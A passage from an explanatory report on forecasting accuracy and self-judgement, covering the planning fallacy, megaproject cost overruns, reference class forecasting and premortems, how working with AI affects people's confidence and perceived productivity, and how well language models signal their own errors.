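| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

More than half of the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

Students who predicted a later date than others generally finished later (a correlation of 0.77), so a supervisor could have used the forecasts to guess who would finish first, but not to guess when each student would finish.

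A thesis is an unusual piece of work, so the researchers asked another 104 students about ordinary tasks they meant to finish within a week. Academic tasks took an average of 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and non-academic tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 instead of 5.0. Students were 74 per cent sure of meeting their dates for academic work but met only 37 per cent of them. They were overconfident by 37 points, about twice the highest figure for the York students' tests of knowledge and calculation.

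In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7 per cent concerned past projects and 3 per cent concerned possible problems. When asked, most could remember finishing something late, but they blamed temporary causes specific to that project, more than they did when explaining a friend's lateness. To a student who blames a visit from relatives for last month's late essay, that delay seems to have no bearing on this month's essay.

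A plan may also feel convincing because each step follows easily from the one before, much as an answer that comes quickly feels right. Buehler and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In their study, students who mentioned the past were no more accurate than the others, but very few mentioned it.

### How far do large projects overrun?

In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Such cases are famous because they are extreme, so they can't show how common overruns are.

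The largest collection of data comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of major projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his data cover more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, going back to 1910. Of these, 91.5 per cent went over budget, over schedule or both. Fewer than 1 per cent met their budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits.

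In 2021, Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester published a more detailed analysis of 2,062 public investments. According to Conversable Economist's summary, *Infrastructure Projects* (2021), average costs were higher than forecast and average benefits were lower in every category, with little change over almost a century. Costs overran by an average of 24 per cent for roads, 40 per cent for rail and 96 per cent for dams. Flyvbjerg and other colleagues had found in 2014 that large dams also took 44 per cent longer to build than planned.

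Flyvbjerg's teams collected cases wherever they could find both a forecast and an outcome, partly from other people's studies, so the projects aren't a random sample. This method favours large public works with good records and leaves out projects cancelled halfway. Other researchers also can't freely check the full database. The figures are good evidence about railways and dams, but weak evidence about a project like a town library's delivery service.

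### Why experience teaches so little

A manager whose projects last five years will complete about eight in a career. Suppose she gives each one an 80 per cent chance of meeting its budget, and five of the eight do. A perfectly calibrated manager would do that badly or worse about one time in five, so her record is only weak evidence that she is overconfident. She also learns the result of her first forecast five years after making it, by which time she may have forgotten her reasons or moved to another job.

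Changing goals make the result harder to interpret. If the client adds a cycle lane to a bridge and the cost rises by 30 per cent, the engineer can say that her forecast didn't include the lane. Sometimes she will be right, but clients often add things, and a forecast that never allows for this will usually be too low. Social Science Space's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2023) lists "uniqueness bias" among the obstacles to learning, because managers who see their project as one of a kind don't look for lessons in others.

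Forecasts can also change what they predict. In a fourth study by Buehler and colleagues, students had either one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Those with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1 days. If a manager turns a generous forecast into a deadline, people may use the extra time, and the forecast will seem accurate. But if an engineer predicts trouble with the foundations, someone may strengthen them, and her warning will then seem mistaken.

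### Honest mistakes or deliberate understatement?

The students had little to gain by misleading anyone. In the study of ordinary tasks, students who were told that the researchers would check the accuracy of their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest. People can therefore be badly wrong about their own projects in good faith.

A transport agency competing for public money has a reason to make its project look cheap. Flyvbjerg argues that planners and promoters often understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. In 2002 he and his colleagues pointed out that forecasts of transport costs hadn't improved in 70 years, and they thought honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes by then. But students who knew they had often finished late still expected to be on time, so a lack of improvement is weak evidence of lying.

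*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people underestimate a task because they enjoy expecting it to be easy. It cites experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. A contractor rewarded for promising an early finish might come to sincerely believe the promise.

The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that cost overruns can appear without bias or deceit. Suppose two possible bridges would each cost 10 million, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12 million. The estimates are right on average. But if the government builds whichever bridge looks cheaper, the estimate for that bridge will average 9.1 million, about 0.9 million below its real cost. How much of the actual overrun this explains depends on how rough the estimates were and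 how many projects competed, and neither is in the records of finished projects.

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the estimate at the time of the decision to build, when the design may still be rough. Overruns are much smaller when measured from the signed contract price, and the difference may come from changes to the project. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that people based their decision on the early estimate. They accept that changes in scope raise costs, but regard the failure to allow for those changes as the underlying error. Their comparison is the better one for anyone deciding whether to start a project, but it doesn't show that the engineers who priced the final design did it badly.

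Economists also question whether the data can show that the projects were a waste of money. Suppose planners forecast that a railway's benefits will be worth three times its cost. If the cost is 40 per cent higher than forecast and the benefits 34 per cent lower, as Flyvbjerg and Bester found on average for rail, the benefits are still 1.4 times the cost. If the planners had forecast benefits worth twice the cost, the same errors would have meant a loss. We therefore can't tell from the size of the errors alone whether a project was worth its cost.

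The data on benefits are thin, too. For transport projects, they are usually first-year passenger or vehicle numbers compared with the forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester agree that figures for a project's whole life would be better, but say that these rarely exist and that projects with a poor first year tend to keep falling short. This supports their claim that forecasts are too optimistic, but doesn't establish how many of the projects were worth building.

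### Connecting the past to the plan

If people neglect their past projects, reminding them should help. In the tutorial experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked one group to recall when they usually finished similar assignments and to keep this in mind while predicting. A second group also had to do two more things before predicting:

1. Work out the date they would finish if they left it as late as usual.
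2. Describe a believable way in which that could happen this time.

A control group made its predictions without either exercise.

| Group | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished in time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past made little difference. Connecting it to the task removed the optimism, but individual predictions were as inaccurate as before. Some were now too late instead of too early, so the errors balanced out on average. The exercise would help a department get its total budget for fifty projects about right, but not find out which projects were going to be late.

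Another remedy is to plan from the finishing date back to the present. The engineer would start with the opening of the bridge, ask what has to happen just before it, and continue until she reached today. *Backward planning* reports four experiments in which people who did this predicted later finishing dates than people who planned forwards. Only the last experiment compared the predictions with actual finishing dates, and it found that the later predictions were also less biased.

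### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished an inside view, which works out a forecast from the details of the project, from an outside view, which uses the results of similar past projects. Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a group of finished projects similar to this one, with records of both the estimate and the outcome.
2. Calculate how far each one overran, as a percentage of its estimate, and put them in order.
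3. Decide what chance of exceeding the budget is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that only that share of the projects exceeded, and add this percentage to the estimate.

Suppose the engineer estimates that a bridge will cost 10 million and finds 20 similar bridges. Ten of them overran by more than 20 per cent, four by more than 60 per cent and two by more than 100 per cent.

| Chance that the budget will be enough | Percentage to add | Budget needed |
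|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 12 million |
| 80% | 60% | 16 million |
| 90% | 100% | 20 million |

One bridge in five overran by more than 60 per cent, so a budget of 16 million gives the client an 80 per cent chance of having enough. This assumes that the new estimate is as optimistic as the old ones. If promoters know that somebody will add 60 per cent, they may lower their estimates to offset the increase. If the client hands over all 16 million at the start, the project may grow to use it, as the students used their second week. The client could instead release the extra 6 million only when the engineer shows why she needs it.

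In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method on finished construction projects. On average, it forecast cost and duration better than two standard methods, and its accuracy depended on how similar the past projects were to the new one. Because the projects were already finished, the test couldn't show whether officials would accept a much higher budget, or what contractors would do once they had it.

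### Which projects count as similar?

If the engineer's bridge carries a railway, she could compare it with other bridges or with rail projects, and neither choice is plainly wrong. Flyvbjerg and Bester found an average overrun of 26 per cent for bridges and 40 per cent for rail, so a 10 million estimate would become either 12.6 or 14 million. She could look only at railway bridges over wide rivers, but she might find just five. The budget with an 80 per cent chance of being enough would then depend on the one or two largest overruns.

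The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about the current one. The tutorial experiment shows how this can fail when deadlines differ. Students said they typically finished assignments 1.3 days before the deadline, which would mean taking 5.7 days for those given one week and 12.7 days for those given two.

| Deadline | Forecast from past assignments | Students' own average forecast | Average days taken |
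|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 2 weeks | 12.7 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

The outside view was less accurate than the students' own guesses, even though those guesses were too optimistic. The tutorial took only an hour, and perhaps people delay an hour's work less than an ordinary assignment. The students were right that this task was different, but they overestimated the difference.

Forecasts made by other people have a similar weakness. In the last study by Buehler and colleagues, observers paid more attention to the students' past performance than the students had, and overestimated how long the students would take.

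Someone who wants a project to go ahead can also choose the comparison group that makes it look cheapest. To guard against this, someone outside the project can choose the group before seeing the overruns. It also helps to report forecasts from two or three reasonable groups. If one group gives a budget of 14 million and another gives 20 million, the client should know that the forecast is uncertain by at least 6 million.

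### Imagining that the project has failed

Reference class forecasting gives a number but doesn't identify what will go wrong. For that, many organisations use the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. Collins, in *The premortem*, gives the steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed badly.
3. Everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure.
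4. They take turns to read out one reason each until the group has a full list.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Writing alone keeps people's views separate, and it is easier to mention a flaw when the leader has asked everyone to explain a failure.

Klein's Harvard Business Review article *Performing a Project Premortem* supports the premortem with a widely repeated figure. It credits Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) with finding that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". According to Collins, the study actually found that people who treated an event as certain to have happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so a team that lists 13 possible causes of failure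 instead of 10 may have added three far-fetched ones.

*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a later paper on helping clinic patients stop smoking, describes the gain as a 30 per cent improvement in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, but the 1989 study didn't test accuracy.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Some teams brainstormed in the usual way, while others held a premortem. Senior academics then rated the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also found more of the rare, serious problems that had occurred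 in the real project on which the exercise was based.

The premortem's advantage is smaller when it is compared with a more similar method. *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the technique, compared it with asking people to imagine the worst case. When 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a more complex plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The thesis also tested teams of army cadets in field exercises. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military method, and took no longer.

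Premortems also make people less confident. In Veinott and colleagues' (2010) study of 178 students, confidence in a plan for an epidemic fell about twice as much after a premortem as after listing the plan's pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been too confident, and the measure couldn't show whether they were.

People don't always act on the risks they identify. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck, and did no more to improve their results. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports on ten teams starting a year-long project.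 On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons why its game might fail. Teams often listed that their game was too complex, but few made it simpler.

A team could guard against this by asking, for each serious risk, what the team will change and who will make the change. It could also ask which causes were within its control, since an engineer can't change the weather but can add two weeks to the schedule to allow for it. None of the controlled experiments tested whether premortems reduce cost overruns, so the case for using them rests mainly on how little time and effort they take and on the better lists of risks in the torpedo exercise.

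### Training people to give probabilities

Classroom training in self-judgement has had small effects, and often lowers confidence without helping people tell their right answers from wrong ones. The best evidence that training can do more comes from forecasting tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence services began in 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a country leaving the eurozone by a certain date. They could revise their forecasts as news arrived, and the organisers graded the forecasts using the Brier score.

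Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive probability training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. In results from the first two years, published in 2014, both training and teamwork improved calibration and resolution, as did putting the best forecasters together in elite teams.

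Welton Chang, Mellers and other colleagues reported in 2016 that training lowered Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. In the earlier example of 20 answers, replacing ratings of 90 and 60 per cent with 70 and 50 lowered the Brier score by about 10 per cent, but it improved only calibration. The trained forecasters also became better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, perhaps because looking up how often something happens gives a different starting point for each question.

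The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes calibration as a simple test of whether such methods work. Organisations could easily use this test, but it would not measure the gain in resolution, which managers need to decide which projects to inspect.

Project managers rarely work under tournament conditions. The volunteers answered many questions with clear outcomes, which were often known within months, and they could not influence the events. A manager has a few projects, waits years for the results and can influence them. She also may not want to write down a 40 per cent chance of finishing on time if her client will read it.

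She can reproduce some of those conditions by forecasting smaller steps, such as whether the council will grant planning permission by March or whether the steel will arrive within two weeks of the agreed date. Ten such forecasts a month would give her more than a hundred results in a year. She could then check whether the permits and deliveries she gives an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time do so about 80 per cent of the time. The results wouldn't show whether her forecasts for the project as a whole are equally reliable.

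## What does working with AI do to people's self-judgement?

In several experiments, people who worked with a chatbot overestimated how well they had done or how much time they had saved. But people also misjudge work they do alone, so a study needs a comparison group working without AI to show what AI changes.

### Law-school problems with a chatbot

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. Each problem appeared beside a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. People had to send at least one message per problem, with no upper limit. They could use a button to copy each problem to paste into the chat.

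Participants working with the chatbot solved 13.0 problems on average and thought they had solved 16.5. Nobody solved more than 16. They had predicted 16.0 before starting, so working through the problems did not correct their overestimate. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, so the chatbot seems to have raised scores by three or four points. GPT-4o did slightly better alone than with a person, averaging 13.7 over 100 runs.

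When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59 per cent of participants described trusting it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Another 22 per cent used it to check answers they had worked out themselves, and 13 per cent treated it as a partner. Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

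The first study had no comparison group of its own and gave people no reason to estimate carefully. In a second study, with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues promised a small bonus for accurate estimates and had one group work without AI.

| Group | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate | Area under the type 2 ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
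| Second study, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

People without AI overestimated their scores by about as much, and were about as good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (last column). AI raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. The title of the press release is therefore overstated. In the first study, people using AI showed more bias than Jansen and colleagues' sample, but that sample came from a different experiment.

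The Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most, seemed to disappear when people used AI. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates a general tendency to guess high from a weaker link between skill and self-estimate. They found both effects in people working without AI, but only the tendency to guess high in people working with it.

In the first study, however, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated their scores by 4.5 points on average, and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. AI had also brought the scores closer together. More than half of the people got 14, 15 or 16, which left few differences in skill to notice. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of their skill, rather than making unskilled people more aware.

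People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. These correlations are weak, and people who rate their own knowledge generously may also rate their test scores generously, so the result doesn't show that learning about AI harms self-judgement.

The size of the error also depends on the model. In the first study, people thought GPT-4o would have solved 17.7 problems alone, four more than it did. Much of their error about their own scores may have come from overestimating the chatbot. If they had used a newer model that solved 19 of the 20, the same estimate of their own score, about 17, might have been too low.

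### Handing over memory, judgement and planning

The effect may depend on which part of the thinking people hand over to AI. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) asked people to make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who had no support. Those who handed over only judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

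Underconfidence is a problem too, because people may redo work that was already right. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which AI tools reduced people's overconfidence but sometimes made their self-assessments less precise.

While these tasks had correct answers, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) used a task closer to an ordinary project. People planned four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each one. Everyone who received advice saw the same text, written by a version of GPT-4, from which the researchers had removed one key step.

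In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice. They asked for it more often when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the second study, 300 people were randomly assigned to see the advice or not. Seeing it raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. The more closely people's plans followed the advice, the more confident they were in both.

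People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step. Their extra confidence may have been partly justified, since more detailed plans can be better. But if the town library's staff used a chatbot to plan their home delivery service, a full page of sensible steps could make them feel well prepared even if it left out insurance for the drivers.

### Who gains most from AI advice?

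How well people judge themselves also affects how much they gain from AI. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time but believes it is 80 will tend to overrule an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, when they should follow it. Someone who underrates themselves will make the opposite mistake and follow the AI when their own answer is better.

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 732 participants, who looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. The AI was an image-recognition model that estimates age, not a chatbot. Two-thirds of the participants saw its estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told these participants that the model was better than the average person but worse than the best.

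Caplin and colleagues used the other half of the photographs to measure each person's unaided accuracy and calibration. They measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and their share of correct answers. About four in five people were overconfident.

People judged 65.5 per cent of the faces correctly without AI, and AI added 6.9 points on average. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more. The table shows the gains the results imply for people one standard deviation above or below average in ability and calibration.

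| Ability | Calibration | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | 9.7 points |
| Low | Poor | 7.0 points |
| High | Good | 5.4 points |
| High | Poor | 2.7 points |

As expected, less confident people lost more when the AI was wrong, while more confident people lost more when it was right. Overall, 68 per cent of those who saw the AI's estimates would have done better by copying them.

Calibration made no clear difference to people who never saw the AI's estimates, which suggests that it matters specifically for using advice. But Caplin and colleagues only measured calibration, without trying to change it. Well-calibrated people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read instructions, so training people to judge themselves better might help less than their results suggest.

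### Developers who felt faster

People who use AI at work often judge it by how much time it seems to save. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared this impression with measured times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen software developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

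| Source | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

If a task took an hour without AI, these developers would have guessed that it took 48 minutes with AI, when it actually took about 71 minutes.

The developers recorded the measured times themselves, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken, but not how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Only comparing many tasks, and adjusting for their difficulty, could reveal the slowdown.

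They misjudged the effect of the tool, but their forecasts were otherwise informative. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, much as the thesis students could tell who would finish first.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. Some may also have accepted slower work because it was easier, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against this as an explanation of the slowdown.

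The study was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, so the AI had less to contribute. Becker and colleagues warned that newer tools might well speed up the same developers.

### What happened when the tools improved

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten developers from the first experiment now took an estimated 18 per cent less time, and 47 new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less. The true change could be anywhere from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the first group, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the second.

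METR thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The experiment also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have put people off. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

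The 19 per cent slowdown therefore no longer describes current AI tools, but it is still good evidence that people can misjudge how AI affects their speed. A developer who felt 20 per cent faster in both experiments would have been badly wrong in the first and perhaps about right in the second, even though their judgement had not improved.

Developers may have some idea where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the public data, estimated a 12 per cent time saving on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying alternatives and didn't calculate how uncertain the difference was.

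Recent self-reported gains are much higher than any of the measured savings. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them not randomly sampled. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the earlier study, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

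Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Someone might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, but this saves them nearly two days only if they would have built the chart without AI. METR (2026) faced the same problem when it used records of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate the time saved. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a loose upper limit on the real gain in productivity.

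On simple tasks, people may use AI without gaining anything. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people chose AI more often than the average prediction, and found no evidence that using AI saved them time or effort.

### Were people rating themselves or the joint result?

A user could object that none of this is a failure of self-knowledge. An engineer may be right to feel more confident when she has a good tool, because her client is paying for a sound bridge, even if she couldn't have designed it alone. Whether this objection works depends on what question participants answered in each study.

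| Study | What people rated | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | How many problems they had solved "using the AI" | Their score with the AI |
| Cheatle and Banks | Confidence in their diagnostic decisions | The accuracy of those decisions |
| Colombatto and colleagues | How confident they were "in planning this event" | Ratings from people who saw no advice |
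| Caplin and colleagues | The chance that someone was over 21, judged without AI | The person's real age |
| Becker and colleagues | How much AI had changed the time their tasks took | Recorded times with and without AI |

The objection is strongest for the event planners. Someone who has just made a plan with good advice can truthfully say that they felt confident planning the event, without claiming that they could have done it alone. The objection doesn't apply to the people who took the law-school test, because they were explicitly asked about the joint result and still overestimated it. It doesn't apply to the developers either, since they were judging what the tool contributed.

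Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how many problems they would have solved without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the test. People seem to have credited the chatbot with the improvement, and using it for about an hour didn't raise their estimate of their own ability.

Longer use may have different effects, especially when people are trying to learn. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which students did 48 per cent better at maths with ChatGPT but 17 per cent worse than a control group in exams. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model didn't recognise that they later did worse in an exam without it. An engineer who always has the tool can reasonably judge herself and the tool together, but if she may have to spot a fault on site without it,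 she needs to estimate her own ability separately.

### Why the usual cues may stop working

When an engineer designs foundations herself, difficult ground takes her more time and more failed attempts than firm ground. She ends up less sure of the result, often rightly. If a chatbot does the work, she might have a design in under a minute for either kind of ground. Even if the difficult ground takes the chatbot longer, she doesn't feel the difficulty.

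The chatbot's explanation may also read just as smoothly when the design is wrong. People tend to treat ease as a sign of truth, as the experiments on fluency without AI showed. So she loses a cue that usually helps, and the smoothness of the explanation may mislead her.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) suggests that AI weakens the links between the quality of what people produce, how well they understand it, how well calibrated they are and how able they think they are. For example, someone who hands in a good structural analysis done without AI usually understands it, but someone who used AI may not. The proposal synthesises other people's research and still needs testing.

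*Harder Than You Think* supports parts of the explanation with eight experiments on outside help in general, involving 2,440 people. People judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay or they had to choose to receive it. Help that arrives immediately and unasked seems easier to mistake for one's own knowledge. A chatbot answers quickly, but people usually have to ask it, so these results don't clearly predict whether its users will make the same mistake.

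The event-planning experiment, which randomly assigned who saw the advice, showed that advice can raise people's confidence in themselves. It didn't show why, but the fluent text or the extra detail in people's plans may have contributed.

Other results fit the explanation poorly. If AI removed a useful cue, people should become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the second law-school study, they scored about the same on this with AI (0.62) as without it (0.61). Perhaps those with AI used other cues, such as whether the chatbot agreed with their first thought. They also spent about 52 minutes on the study, compared with 25 for the group without AI, so many may have done some of the reasoning themselves. The results from Cheatle and Banks also fit poorly, because people who handed over both memory and judgement should have had the fewest cues of their own, yet they were underconfident.

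Welsch, one of the researchers on the law-school studies, suggests in comments published by Aalto University that people who send only one prompt get too little information to judge the answer, and that sending several might help. This is a guess, because the studies didn't require anyone to send more than one.

None of these experiments varied the fluency of the AI's text while keeping its content the same. Researchers could do this by writing the same right and wrong answers in polished and clumsy versions, then asking people how confident they were in each. If polish raised confidence equally for right and wrong answers, that would be direct evidence that fluency misleads people. To test whether people also judge answers worse when they lose their own effort as a cue, researchers could have some participants attempt each problem before seeing the answer, and check whether they were better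 at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

In the meantime, the engineer can rely less on how right the answer feels and more on checks, such as recalculating a load or comparing the design with a similar bridge. She could also ask the chatbot how sure it is, but that helps only if its stated confidence is lower when its answers are wrong.

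## Do AI systems know when they are likely to be wrong?

Suppose an engineer gets 100 pieces of advice about a bridge from a chatbot, and 80 are right. She has time to check 20. If the chatbot gives every answer the same confidence, she has to pick at random and will find about four of the 20 mistakes. If 15 of the mistakes are among the 20 answers with the lowest confidence, she can check those 20 answers and find 15 mistakes. The chatbot is equally accurate in both cases, but its resolution is much better in the second.

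In *Metacognitive sensitivity* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Lee, Pruitt and colleagues argue that we should therefore judge AI advisers on resolution as well as accuracy. They start from a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs of people looked for the odd one out among faint patterns. Pairs who told each other how confident they were gained from working together when both were about equally good at the task, but combining their views did harm when one was much better. Pescetelli and colleagues later found that pairs of people gained more when their members had better resolution. Lee and colleagues outline ways to test whether the same holds for a person and an AI system, but report no experiments of their own.

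### Three ways to get confidence from a language model

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers can measure the model's confidence from those probabilities or from the finished text.

| Method | Example | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | The model names Canberra as Australia's capital and adds "85% confident" | One extra line of output | The number depends on how the question is worded |
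| Read the word probabilities | "Canberra" had a probability of 0.7 when the model wrote it | Access to the probabilities, which not every company gives | Less reliable for models that reason before answering |
| Compare repeated answers | Eight of ten attempts give Canberra | Several times the computing cost | A model can repeat the same mistake |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares how much access to the model and how much computing each method needs. Researchers who compare a model's repeated answers usually group them by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. Comparing answers this way resembles Koriat's account of human confidence, in which people feel sure when their thoughts agree. In both cases, agreement is misleading on questions where most of the answers or thoughts are wrong.

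Early studies found that word probabilities were well calibrated on some multiple-choice tests. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that these probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working largely determines the answer, so the final word can have a high probability even if the working was shaky.

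Most users can gauge a model's confidence only by asking it for a number, and small changes in the request matter. *Metacognition in LLMs* describes a 2026 study by Dai in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than 75 per cent of the ratings fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

### Which answers will a model take back?

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions on subjects ranging from made-up words to the sizes of numbers. On most of them, the model answered and then had to keep or withdraw its answer. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. A model that withdrew half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones would score 40 points. A model that kept every answer would score zero, however accurate it was.

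Eight models averaged well above 15 points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39. Five others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly every answer, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90 per cent of its answers, although almost all of them were right. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six deliberately misleading questions wrong, and kept and bet on every one of those answers.

Sonnet's lead is less solid than it looks, because nearly half of its average across the five question sets comes from its score of 93 points on one set. It got only two of that set's 88 questions wrong, so the score depends heavily on those two answers. Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring as largely inverted, but reports a correlation of 0.16, which suggests that they are nearly unrelated. Either way, a buyer can't assume that the most accurate model is also the best at flagging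 its mistakes.

Other measures point to moderate resolution. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 for mathematics and 0.77 for science and technology when models stated their confidence. Chance would give 0.5. *Metacognition in LLMs* concludes from a wide range of studies that resolution is generally weak to moderate, and that results on calibration depend on the task.

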